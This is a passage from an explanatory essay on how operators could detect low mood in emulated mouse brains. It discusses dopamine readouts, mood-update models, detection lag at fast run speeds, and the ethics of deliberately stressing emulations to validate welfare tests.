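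| Rewards are worth half as much | 5 | Normal | 73 percent |
| Choices are half as consistent | 10 | Normal | 73 percent |
| The dopamine signal is half as strong | 5 | Half | 88 percent |

Dopamine is mainly involved in learning and wanting. To look for a loss of liking, researchers could also record from the back of the ventral pallidum, where neurons in living rats fire faster when liking reactions are stronger. If pallidal activity stays normal while the dopamine bursts shrink, the emulation has probably lost motivation rather than pleasure.

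Researchers can also hold an emulation's inputs fixed. A living mouse never takes exactly the same sip twice, and stress may change its appetite or sense of taste. In an emulation, researchers could give a stressed copy and an unstressed copy identical spikes from the taste neurons and identical hunger signals. Any remaining difference in the bursts would have to come from elsewhere in the brain.

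### From spikes to parameters

Researchers can't interpret these readings without a tested formula that converts neural activity into a model parameter. The evidence from depressed people is suggestive but mixed. *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* (Mahmud and Efremov, 2026) reviews several brain-scanning studies in which depressed people had weaker prediction-error signals, and some in which the signals were weakest in people with the most anhedonia. But another study found normal signals in people with mild to moderate depression. Scans also don't measure the firing of individual dopamine neurons, which researchers would read in an emulation.

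Air puffs and foot shocks inhibit some dopamine neurons and excite others, so an average over all of them could hide a change. A burst of firing could also reflect relief, because according to *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Extinction-Deficient Mice* (Gunduz-Cinar, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), dopamine neurons signal a kind of prediction error when an expected unpleasant event doesn't happen.

*Stress-impaired reward pathway promotes distinct feeding behavior patterns* found that dopamine rose in normal mice 10 to 30 minutes after they began to feed, but not in mice kept alone. This difference is an effect of stress on the reward system, but the rise is much too slow to be a prediction error.

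Researchers would have to develop the formula in living animals. They could test it by changing the value of a reward in known ways, such as by offering more sugar, feeding the animal first or pairing the taste with illness. The output of a good formula should change to match, even in animals not used to develop it. Checking the formula against reward sensitivities estimated from choices wouldn't be enough, because researchers can't separate sensitivity from consistency using choices alone. They would then need to repeat the reward tests in the emulation, because a formula that works in a mouse may fail in an imperfect copy.

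### Low readings from badly set synapses

A wiring map omits synaptic strengths, so engineers have to estimate them. If they set the synapses that carry taste signals to the dopamine neurons at half their proper strength, sugar will produce half the normal dopamine burst and the emulation will learn to value it half as much. This pattern matches the second row of the table, although nothing bad has happened to the emulation.

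The reading would be accurate in one sense, since sugar would have less effect on what the emulation learns and does, but the cause would be a construction error that better housing wouldn't fix. A fault of this kind should be present from the first run, whereas a loss caused by stress should appear later, and only in the stressed copy. Recordings of the same animal's dopamine neurons from before the scan would also help distinguish the two.

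The opposite error is more dangerous. If the synapses are twice as strong as they should be, an emulation that has lost half its reward sensitivity will still produce a normal burst, and its operators may conclude that it is fine.

Eon Systems' fly has dopamine neurons but cannot learn, so there are no prediction errors to read in their spikes.

Even an accurate reading could show only that rewards have less influence on an emulation's learning and choices, not whether the emulation feels less pleasure, or feels anything. The learning rule fits on one line of code, and few people would say that a program running it enjoys its rewards.

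Reading an emulation's activity need not cause it any additional distress. Recording from a living mouse's dopamine neurons usually requires surgery, but software can copy an emulation's spikes to a file without altering the run. Operators wouldn't have to keep the emulation hungry or frighten it, because they could record its responses to ordinary meals. They could also apply a better formula to the saved recordings years later, without running the emulation again.

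## How mood builds up, and how late a test detects it in a fast emulation

Operators who read an emulation's recordings a day late will learn about a low mood a day late, which is almost three years for an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time. How often they need to check the recordings depends on how quickly mood builds up. The best measurements of this come from people playing games of chance and cover minutes rather than weeks.

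### Better or worse than expected

Paul and Mendl suggest that events shift mood by being better or worse than predicted, drawing partly on research in people. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) build on the same idea in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, where mood tracks recent reward prediction errors. They think this is useful because rewards often rise and fall together. An animal that finds more fruit than it expected on several trees should expect more on the next tree too, and a good mood raises its expectations faster than learning about each tree separately would.

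Their main evidence comes from a gambling experiment. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Recent events predicted their happiness much better than their total winnings did:

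happiness = *w*₀ + the sum over past choices of *γ*ᵏ × (*w*₁ × certain reward + *w*₂ × expected value of the gamble + *w*₃ × prediction error).

Here *k* is the number of choices made since the event, *w*₀ is the person's baseline, and the other weights show how much each kind of event matters. The forgetting factor, *γ*, averaged 0.61, so a win five choices ago had 8 percent of the effect of a win just now. Prediction errors had more influence than expected values. The equation explained about 47 percent of the variation in a typical participant's ratings.

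The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. The entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists one independent replication, which mostly confirmed the results. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) adds that happiness rose and fell with surprises about how likely a reward was, which helped people learn the task, but not with surprises about its size, which didn't help them learn.

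### Whether first impressions last

In Rutledge's equation, the last few events matter most. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares it with a model in which mood depends on a fading sum of past expectations, each of which is the average of all outcomes so far. Earlier outcomes have more weight in this model because they are part of more expectations. Without fading, the first of ten outcomes would have 29 times the weight of the tenth. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, it would still have about three times the weight.

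This model predicted people's next mood rating better than Rutledge's did, in adults and adolescents and in people with and without depression. The advantage was slight when wins and losses came at random (a median squared error of 0.0165 against 0.0171) and larger in depressed adolescents (0.0043 against 0.0072). But the model also includes a term for prediction errors, which still gives recent outcomes more weight, so Keren and colleagues do not conclude that early events matter more overall. Their tasks lasted 40 minutes at most.

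If the finding extends to emulations, the first hours after startup could affect mood for longer than later hours do. It may not extend to them, because "early" in these experiments meant early in an unfamiliar game, whereas an emulated rat would start with a lifetime of memories.

### The update rule

A simple rule produces the same kind of fading memory. After each event,

new mood = old mood + *h* × (prediction error − old mood).

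Mood moves a fraction *h* of the way toward the latest prediction error. Rutledge's forgetting factor corresponds to an *h* of 0.39. *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (Eldar and Niv, 2015) used 0.1 in its simulations. Both values seem too high for a mood that takes weeks to develop.

Suppose instead that *h* is 0.02, mood starts at zero and every prediction error is −1. After *n* events, mood is −(1 − 0.98ⁿ), which is halfway to its floor of −1 after about 35 events. Harding's rats faced at most two bad events a day in their unpredictable cages. At that rate, mood would take two and a half weeks to get halfway to its floor, or one day if *h* were 0.39.

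The value of 0.02 is an assumption. Raoult and colleagues point out that nobody knows how long a surprise affects an animal, or how soon a repeated surprise becomes normal.

### When hardship becomes normal

An animal that learns eventually stops being surprised by a repeated hardship. Suppose every event has a value of −1, and the animal expects zero at first but moves its expectation a tenth of the way toward the actual value after each event. The table compares its mood with that of an animal that never adjusts its expectations, with *h* = 0.02 for both.

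| Bad events so far | Latest prediction error, if expectations adapt | Mood, if expectations adapt | Mood, if expectations never adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.66 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 20 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| 50 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.64 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.87 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.98 |

The adapting animal's mood is lowest after about 20 events and is back to neutral after 200, although nothing has improved. This may be realistic for mild hardship. Parker's rats, for example, may have grown used to their disturbances. A return to neutral is much less plausible for an emulation with a pain signal that never stops. The emulation would soon fully expect the signal, and the model would then predict a neutral mood.

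Eldar and colleagues describe two ways low mood can persist. In the first, an animal learns less from bad surprises than from good ones. If outcomes of 1 and −1 are equally likely and the animal learns half as fast from the bad ones, its expectation settles around 0.33. The average outcome is zero, so the animal is disappointed by 0.33 on average, and its mood stays near −0.33.

In the second, a bad mood makes outcomes seem worse than they are, which causes more disappointment. Eldar and Niv found some evidence of this in 56 people who won or lost $7 in a draw between rounds of a slot-machine game. Among those prone to unstable moods, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw, and losers preferred the ones they had played before it. The effect only just reached significance in each of the two groups tested (p = 0.05).

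Neither mechanism explains lasting misery under constant hardship. Even a slow learner eventually expects an outcome that never varies. When Eldar and Niv simulated a learner with a strong mood bias and a constant outcome, its mood swung between good and bad instead of staying low.

Other models avoid the problem by not relying on surprise alone. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts models in which mood follows changes in reward with the team's earlier model, in which mood follows the average reward minus the cost of getting it. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) includes a comparison between each outcome and a fixed level that the subject aspires to. If that level is zero and every outcome is −1, the comparison stays at −1 however long the hardship lasts. But Dubey and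 colleagues chose this design to study how it affects learning in simulated agents, so their results aren't evidence that animals feel this way.

Research on depression also suggests that surprises are only part of the explanation. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* was based on healthy people. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* looked at depression and found, in a laboratory sample of 74 people, that more severe depression went with a lower baseline, *w*₀ (a correlation of about −0.5), but not with a weaker response to prediction errors. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that depression went with a slightly weaker response once they separated it from anxiety, which seems to strengthen the response. They also linked a lower baseline to the symptoms that depression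 and anxiety share.

The baseline appears to be a fairly stable trait. When Carrillo and colleagues tested 163 healthy volunteers twice, two weeks apart, the baseline was one of the two most important parameters with satisfactory reliability. But Rutledge's equation takes the baseline as given, so it cannot explain how someone's baseline became low.

### Detection lag

Detection lag is the sum of the time mood takes to shift, the time testing takes (including any wait for the next check), and the time people take to respond. The total in subjective time is what matters to the emulation. A mood shift takes the same subjective time however fast the computer runs, but people respond in outside time, so a faster emulation experiences a longer wait for their response.

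| Speed of the emulation | Subjective time in one outside hour | Outside time in one subjective day | Subjective time while a person takes ten minutes to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/120 of real time | 30 seconds | 120 days | 5 seconds |
| Real time | 1 hour | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| 100 times real time | 4 days | 14 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1,000 times real time | Almost 42 days | 86 seconds | 7 days |

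At 1,000 times real time, hourly checks are almost 42 subjective days apart. With two bad events per subjective day, about 83 would occur between checks. In the model with adapting expectations, an episode of low mood could begin just after one check, reach its worst point and be mostly over by the next. If the operators left at five on Friday and returned at nine on Monday, the emulation would spend more than seven subjective years unattended.

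Large, detailed simulations may have the opposite problem. At 1/120 of real time, the speed of the Fudan simulation, people can respond within seconds of subjective time, but mood would take almost six years of outside time to fall halfway. Scheduling tests by the outside clock would also be a mistake here, because a daily test would interrupt the emulation every 12 subjective minutes.

### Ways to shorten the lag

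Operators of a fast emulation could schedule automatic checks in subjective time, slow or pause the emulation until someone has looked at it, or keep a running total of bad events as an early warning. The table compares these remedies at 1,000 times real time, with two bad events a day and an *h* of 0.02. It assumes that expectations don't adapt, that a check is quick and detects mood once it is halfway to its floor, and that people need ten minutes to respond. The running total triggers an alarm when the predicted mood reaches −0.2, after 12 events.

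| Arrangement | Subjective days before the mood shift or alarm | Wait for a check | Human response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly check by the outside clock | 17.5 | Up to 41.7 | 6.9 | Up to 66.1 |
| Automatic check every subjective day | 17.5 | Up to 1 | 6.9 | Up to 25.4 |
| Automatic daily check, with a pause at the first alarm | 17.5 | Up to 1 | 0 | Up to 18.5 |
| Running total of bad events, with a pause at the first alarm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

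Calls, sleep and movement in the home cage are the best signs of mood to check automatically. If operators ran a judgment bias test every day, they would have to run it on restored copies, so that the emulation didn't learn what the ambiguous cues lead to.

If a test detects low mood only once it is 80 percent of the way to its floor, automatic checks would miss it until about 80 bad events (40 subjective days) had passed, rather than 35 events. A more sensitive test would cause more false alarms. At 1,000 times real time, a check made every subjective day runs 1,000 times per outside day, so a 5 percent false alarm rate means 50 false alarms per outside day, and people would soon stop responding to them. Requiring three positive results in a row would cut this to about one per outside week if the errors were independent, but it would add two subjective days to the lag. The errors probably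 wouldn't be independent, since a fault in the virtual body could affect every check.

Slowing the emulation reduces the subjective time that passes while people decide what to do, and pausing it stops that time completely. Neither does anything about the days before the alarm or relieves a low mood. If the operators pause an emulation that has companions, they have to pause the companions too, or the emulation will seem to them to have frozen.

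Pausing the emulation so a person can check it routinely, and not only after an alarm, slows it down a lot. If a ten-minute check follows every subjective day, each day takes 686 seconds instead of 86, and the average speed drops from 1,000 times real time to about 126. With one check per subjective week, the average speed would be about 500 times real time. Operators who wanted results quickly would be tempted to check less often.

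Software could log each event and use the update rule to keep a running estimate of mood, before any behavior changed. Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, calculated the moods of 22 people this way but didn't ask them how they felt, so they couldn't check whether the results were right. Eldar and Niv asked their participants, and found an average correlation of only 0.31 between calculated and reported mood. That may be good enough for deciding when to examine an emulation more closely, but not for concluding that it is fine.

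The total also misses whatever the engineers didn't think to log. It would probably include shocks and lost fights, but might leave out the lack of a companion or a stomachache caused by a badly modeled gut. The emulation's response to ordinary rewards might give a warning that doesn't depend on what the engineers logged. Eldar, Roth and colleagues (2018) report in *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* that people's mood fluctuations can be predicted from how clearly their reward-learning signals can be decoded.

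If the software counts only surprises, its estimate will return to neutral under constant hardship, as in the model with adapting expectations. Operators could also keep an average of how good or bad events have been, regardless of expectations. This would detect an emulation that is always hungry, but it would also keep flagging one that has got used to damp bedding.

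## Is it right to make an emulation miserable in order to validate a test?

A test for low mood is useful only if it gives a positive result when an emulation's mood is low. Researchers have no independent way to find out how an animal feels, so they check such tests by making some animals miserable and seeing whether their scores change. If researchers did the same with emulations, they would harm some emulations to protect later ones.

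In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls a more general form of this problem a "diabolic dialectic". The research we need to prevent suffering in machines may be the first to cause it.

### Four weeks of damp bedding

An experimenter who wanted to lower an emulated mouse's mood would probably start with chronic mild stress, which Willner's group developed in the late 1980s. By 2016 it had appeared in more than 1,300 publications.

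*HCN2 channels in the ventral tegmental area regulate behavioral responses* includes a timetable for exposing mice to two stressors a day for five weeks. On the first Monday, the mice spent an hour in a cold room and a night in a cage containing 250 milliliters of water. On Tuesday, they spent an hour in a plastic cone that held them still and a night without bedding. Later that week, they faced a tilted cage, a flashing light, overcrowding, a reversal of day and night, and a night without food or water.

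These stressors are mild only compared with Katz's shocks and 40-hour fasts. Some schedules are harsher, such as the four-week one in *Molecular hydrogen increases resilience to stress in mice*, which included five-minute swims in cold water and a minute with a clamp on the tail.

Most laboratories that use chronic mild stress consider it reliable, according to *Reliability of the chronic mild stress model of depression* (Willner, 2016). Three laboratories in the survey did not see the typical effect, but two of them had stressed their animals for only 10 or 14 days. Another nine said that the method sometimes failed. None reported the opposite effect, such as stressed animals drinking more sugar. But Willner's own group had trouble getting the method to work again after moving to another university.

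Fifty-eight percent of laboratories didn't answer Willner's survey, in large part because he sent it as a Google form, which was hard to open in China. Only 17 percent of laboratories there replied, compared with 60 percent elsewhere. Markov and Novosadova (2022), in *Chronic Unpredictable Mild Stress Model of Depression*, suspect that some of the laboratories that didn't answer had failed to reproduce the effect, which is also possible.

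Markov and Novosadova's point about sleep is more important for emulations. Experimenters usually apply the stressors during the day, when rats and mice sleep, and lost sleep makes rats drink more sugar water, which works against the drop they are looking for. In an emulation with badly modeled sleep, the balance between the two effects could be quite different.

Individual animals also respond differently to stress. In *Resilient Phenotype in Chronic Mild Stress Paradigm*, experimenters stressed 110 rats for two weeks, then classed 78 as anhedonic and 32 as resilient based on how their sugar drinking had changed. They probably misclassified some rats, since drinking also varies by chance. Still, chronic mild stress seems better at lowering a group's average sugar drinking than at reliably producing anhedonia in a particular animal.

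### Eighty subject-weeks in 40 minutes

If an experimenter puts 20 copies of one emulated mouse through four weeks of chronic mild stress at 1,000 times real time, with enough computers to run all the copies at once, the experiment takes 40 minutes. Together, the copies go through 1,120 stressors and 80 subject-weeks of possible misery. The experimenter could run the experiment 35 times in a day, for a total of almost 54 subject-years.

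Stressing living mice takes time because someone has to wet the bedding and tilt the cages, and that person can see when a mouse looks ill. An experiment on emulated mice could be over before anyone checked on the copies.

The experimenter would also learn less from 20 copies than from 20 mice, because if the scanned mouse was resilient, all the copies might keep their preference for sugar. Stressing one copy and testing it repeatedly from a snapshot would take only four subject-weeks and a few hours. Three stressed runs with different random noise would take 12 subject-weeks.

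Twenty copies may not suffer 20 times as much as one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers how much moral weight to give several emulations of the same brain, and connects this to the value people place on diversity. Someone who values diversity might think that 20 identical happy mice are hardly better than one. The argument is less convincing for misery, because a mouse's pain is no milder when another mouse is in exactly the same state.

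Exact duplicates would also add little to the experiment. Useful runs each have different noise, so the copies soon have different experiences. For example, a change in the lighting might wake one copy but not another. Even someone who thinks exact duplicates count only once should therefore count all 80 subject-weeks.

Duplicates might still arise if a computer did every calculation twice to catch errors, and it could then be unclear how many minds there were. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* describes two duplicate minds, with each part of one paired with the matching part of the other. The pairs form a system that works in the same way, so functionalism seems to imply a third mind. This may be a reason to doubt functionalism, but an experimenter can avoid the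 problem by not duplicating the calculations.

### Deleting the miserable copies

Deleting the copies afterwards would not undo the four weeks of misery, but it could prevent more. Rats can take more than two weeks to recover their preference for sugar after the stress ends. If that delay reflects low mood, deleting all 20 copies immediately would spare them at least 40 more subject-weeks of low mood. But the copies would also lose any good life they might have had after recovering.

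People disagree about whether deleting an emulation is itself a harm. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that deleting an emulated human is abhorrent if no other copy exists. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg says that death is bad partly because it is irreversible, and that an emulation restored from a backup loses only its recent memories. On either view, an experimenter who kept the original snapshot could delete all 20 copies without doing anything as bad as killing 20 mice. But the main harm in this experiment is the stress, which keeping a backup doesn't reduce.

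Restoring an emulation can even make the harm worse by removing limits on how often operators can repeat it. A living mouse would eventually get used to damp bedding or die, but an emulation that operators keep restoring does neither. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) tell the story of Emma, a human emulation whose makers repeatedly cause her stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts. They also erase her memories and return her to earlier, more productive states, and one stage of this lasts about 10 million subjective years. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that it plausibly wrongs Emma too.

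Some harm may also occur before the stress experiment begins. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations as an ethical issue, and engineers would probably discard many before they had one good enough to test.

### Arguments for and against the experiment

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging how we treat virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* says we should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Sandberg argues that because it is hard to prove whether software suffers, we should err on the side of caution. It is cruel to withhold a painkiller from an emulated mouse that needs one, and giving one unnecessarily does little harm.

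Under Sandberg's rule, someone who approves of putting living mice through chronic mild stress, as laboratories regularly do, could approve of the same experiment on an emulation. His suggested precautions, virtual painkillers and leaving out the pain system, don't help much when the experiment is meant to lower mood. Sandberg recognizes that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations that need care. These might suffer more than a living mouse would, for example if being able to stop a harm gave them no relief, so the mouse's suffering is a poor guide to how bad the experiment could be for them.

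Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, which would probably rule out building the emulated mouse at all. He argues that we should never risk increasing total suffering without very good reasons. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in a machine, so nobody can calculate the risk. A few researchers could also determine the quality of life of a vast number of future minds.

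One could reply that 80 subject-weeks is a limited harm, unlike the explosion of suffering that Metzinger fears, and that protecting later emulations might be a very good reason for it. This reply is fair if the experiment stays in one laboratory, but the same software could be used to repeat it thousands of times. A ban could also end, or fail, before anyone has a validated test. Metzinger wants researchers to study consciousness and suffering during the ban, and research on living animals could provide part of what they need.

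He also suggests engineering systems so that they cannot suffer. He lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself, and argues that blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. This might protect emulations built for other purposes. But an emulation that could not suffer would have little need of a test for misery, and would probably be unsuitable for validating one.

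Others doubt that emulations could feel anything. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) summarizes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as how neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. A program that reproduced only what the neurons do would then lack something consciousness requires.

If Mandelbaum is right, emulations feel nothing, so the experiment hurts nobody. But then there is also no welfare reason to do it, though someone might still want the test for drug research. The possibility that he is right is not enough to justify the risk. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) compares people who ignore such risks to a pest exterminator who hears what may be knocking inside a sealed building and releases the gas anyway.

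Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, endorses an argument that even a chance of consciousness well below 0.1 percent is too large to ignore. At 0.1 percent, the expected harm of 80 subject-weeks of misery is about 13 hours, which could seem acceptable for a better test. But researchers can only validate a mood test on a good emulation, and if consciousness depends on function, a good emulation is much more likely to feel something than a bad one, so the experiment would be most likely to do harm when it was most useful.

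The most direct argument for the experiment is that it could prevent much more misery than it causes. Say that a test already detects half of all episodes of low mood, the experiment would help researchers raise this to 60 percent, and each detection spares an emulation four subject-weeks. The experiment then pays for its 80 subject-weeks after

80 / (0.1 × 4) = 200

later episodes. If harmless methods could have raised the detection rate to 58 percent, the experiment adds only two percentage points, and it takes 1,000 episodes to break even. The benefit also depends on operators acting on the results.

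In a world full of emulations, a thousand episodes of misery would not be many, but some emulations would already have lost companions or spent weeks with faulty bodies. Researchers could validate the test on them, just as psychiatrists study people who have been through disasters. The argument for deliberately making an emulation miserable is stronger for the first few emulations, because waiting for accidents would leave them unprotected in the meantime. But at that stage the number of later episodes is a guess, and researchers who want to run the experiment have a reason to guess high.

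### A limit that no benefit can override

Savulescu's *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals* discusses the principles that the philosophers David DeGrazia and Tom Beauchamp proposed for animal research. Researchers must have no alternative method, cause no unnecessary harm, and expect enough value to justify the harm they cause. They must also meet the animals' basic needs, unless failing to do so is an unavoidable part of a justified experiment. The sixth principle sets an upper limit on harm.

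The chronic mild stress schedule works largely by depriving its subjects, in turn, of most of the basic needs on DeGrazia and Beauchamp's list, which include food, clean water, safe shelter, rest, freedom of movement and freedom from distress. An experimenter who appealed to the exception would have to show that no other method could validate the test, and nobody has yet tried the other methods.

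Savulescu uses a thought experiment to defend some harm to research subjects. An epidemic makes everyone unconscious, and only one person in six recovers. Doctors can kill that person to save the other five. Anyone who didn't know whether they would recover should choose this policy, because it raises their chance of survival from one in six to five in six. Savulescu then asks what rules for animal research we would choose if we might be reborn as a laboratory animal.

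The thought experiment fits emulations better than mice in one respect, because the benefits would go to other emulations rather than to another species. But the people the doctors kill are unconscious, whereas the stressed copies would be awake for most of four weeks. Someone might accept a small risk of painless death and still refuse a small risk of prolonged misery.

An upper limit on suffering is meant to stop researchers from justifying any amount of it by promising a large enough benefit. A fixed limit could cause more misery overall if it ruled out a severe experiment that would have prevented thousands of worse episodes. One reason to keep the limit anyway is that researchers can estimate the harm to their subjects far better than the later benefit, which they usually have an interest in overstating.

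Snapshots create a loophole in such a limit. If the limit applies only to each run, an operator could keep restoring one emulation from a snapshot and put it through a thousand four-week runs, each within the limit, and it would remember none of them. Operators would also need a limit on the total subjective time that all copies spend under stress.

A human emulation could at least volunteer. Live Science reports that it is still an open question whether an emulation should be allowed to undergo very painful experiments if its operators will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. A person might agree before being copied, but the copy would undergo the experiment. It should be able to stop the experiment at any point, even if its operators think it agreed to continue.

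### Laws written for living animals

The European Union's Directive 2010/63 classifies animal experiments by how much suffering they cause. Its examples of severe procedures include inescapable electric shock to produce learned helplessness, and forced swimming until the animal is exhausted. Chronic mild stress is not among these examples, and its category would depend on the schedule of stressors, because long-lasting mild distress counts as moderate and long-lasting moderate distress as severe. The directive also prohibits severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve, although a member state can make an exception for exceptional scientific reasons.

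All this applies only to live vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). British law covers the same groups and, as Bostrom describes, requires separate licenses for the project, the people and the building. Researchers would need approval to record from a living mouse before its brain is scanned, but not to stress the emulation afterwards, even with inescapable shocks.

Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act does not cover even the living rats and mice that laboratories use most. He doubts that extending the Act to emulations would protect them well, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Bostrom suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research, which are to replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and refine methods to reduce suffering. Neither author describes an existing law that protects emulations.

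Replacement, the first of the three Rs, could even encourage the stress experiment. A laboratory that stressed emulated mice instead of living ones could report that it had replaced its animals. If the emulations can suffer, the suffering would continue but no longer appear in the official statistics.

### Validating a test without causing misery

Researchers could learn a lot about a mood test before making any emulation miserable. No one has tried any of the methods below on an emulation.

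| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Improve conditions for some copies | The score rises when life gets better | Whether the test detects severe low mood |
| Simulate mood-lifting drugs | The score responds to brain chemistry as it does in animals | Whether the drug changed mood or only motivation |
| Compare emulations of different animals | Several tests agree on which individuals are worse off | Whether the tests are measuring mood |
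| Compare with recordings from animals already studied | An unstressed emulation resembles unstressed animals | Whether a miserable emulation would resemble stressed animals |
| Use very short exposures | The test detects a brief bad state | Whether it detects a lasting one |

It is best to start by improving conditions. An experimenter could leave one copy in an ordinary cage and give another copy shelter, companions and things to climb. If the better-housed copy scores higher, the test can detect at least some differences in mood. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the copy in the ordinary cage may already have been content. The experimenter should not take the furnishings away later, since losing them might lower the copy's mood.

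Validating a test with drugs may still require stressing the emulation first. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression* found that drugs that increase dopamine activity raised animals' sucrose preference by 1.34 standard deviations. But all 27 animal studies used a disease model, most often some form of chronic stress, so the review doesn't show how these drugs would affect an emulation that was never stressed. Only four of the studies reported blinding. Dopamine drugs might also increase wanting without improving mood. Conventional antidepressants may be a better choice, but they reverse the effects of chronic mild stress only after repeated doses, so the emulation would need to reproduce the slow changes they cause.

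Using natural variation in mood to validate a test requires many brains. If two tests have a true correlation of 0.3, researchers need about 85 individuals for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, or 29 if the correlation is 0.5. Agreement between the tests could also come from a shared cause other than mood, such as fatigue.

Researchers could compare emulations with living animals that have already been stressed. They could look for a pattern of neural activity that separates stressed from unstressed mice, and check whether it also does so in mice that were not used to find it. An unstressed emulation should lack the pattern. If it shows the pattern from its first minute, either the engineers have made a mistake or the mouse they copied was miserable.

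Very short exposures would spare the subjects most of the harm, but they would probably validate a test of emotion rather than mood. In Willner's survey, 37 of the 53 laboratories that found the method reliable said they needed more than two weeks of stress to see an effect. Experimenters also don't know which parts of the schedule they could drop. *Comparative analysis of multiple chronic unpredictable mild stress paradigms in mice* compared several schedules, but changed the duration, the frequency of stress and the housing together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

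Combining the last two methods might come closest to a real validation. Some mice will already have been chronically stressed for other research. Engineers could scan 20 of them, along with 20 unstressed mice, and run each emulation for ten minutes while recording its response to drops of sugar. The stressed emulations would spend a total of three hours and 20 minutes in whatever mood they had inherited, about 1/4,000 of 80 subject-weeks. If the living mice had learned a judgment bias task before the scan, their emulations could take that test too.

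This would still create 20 possibly miserable minds, though briefly, and it would need 40 brain scans. It would also fail if the scans missed the hormones and neuromodulators that carry part of a mood, because a good test might then seem not to work.
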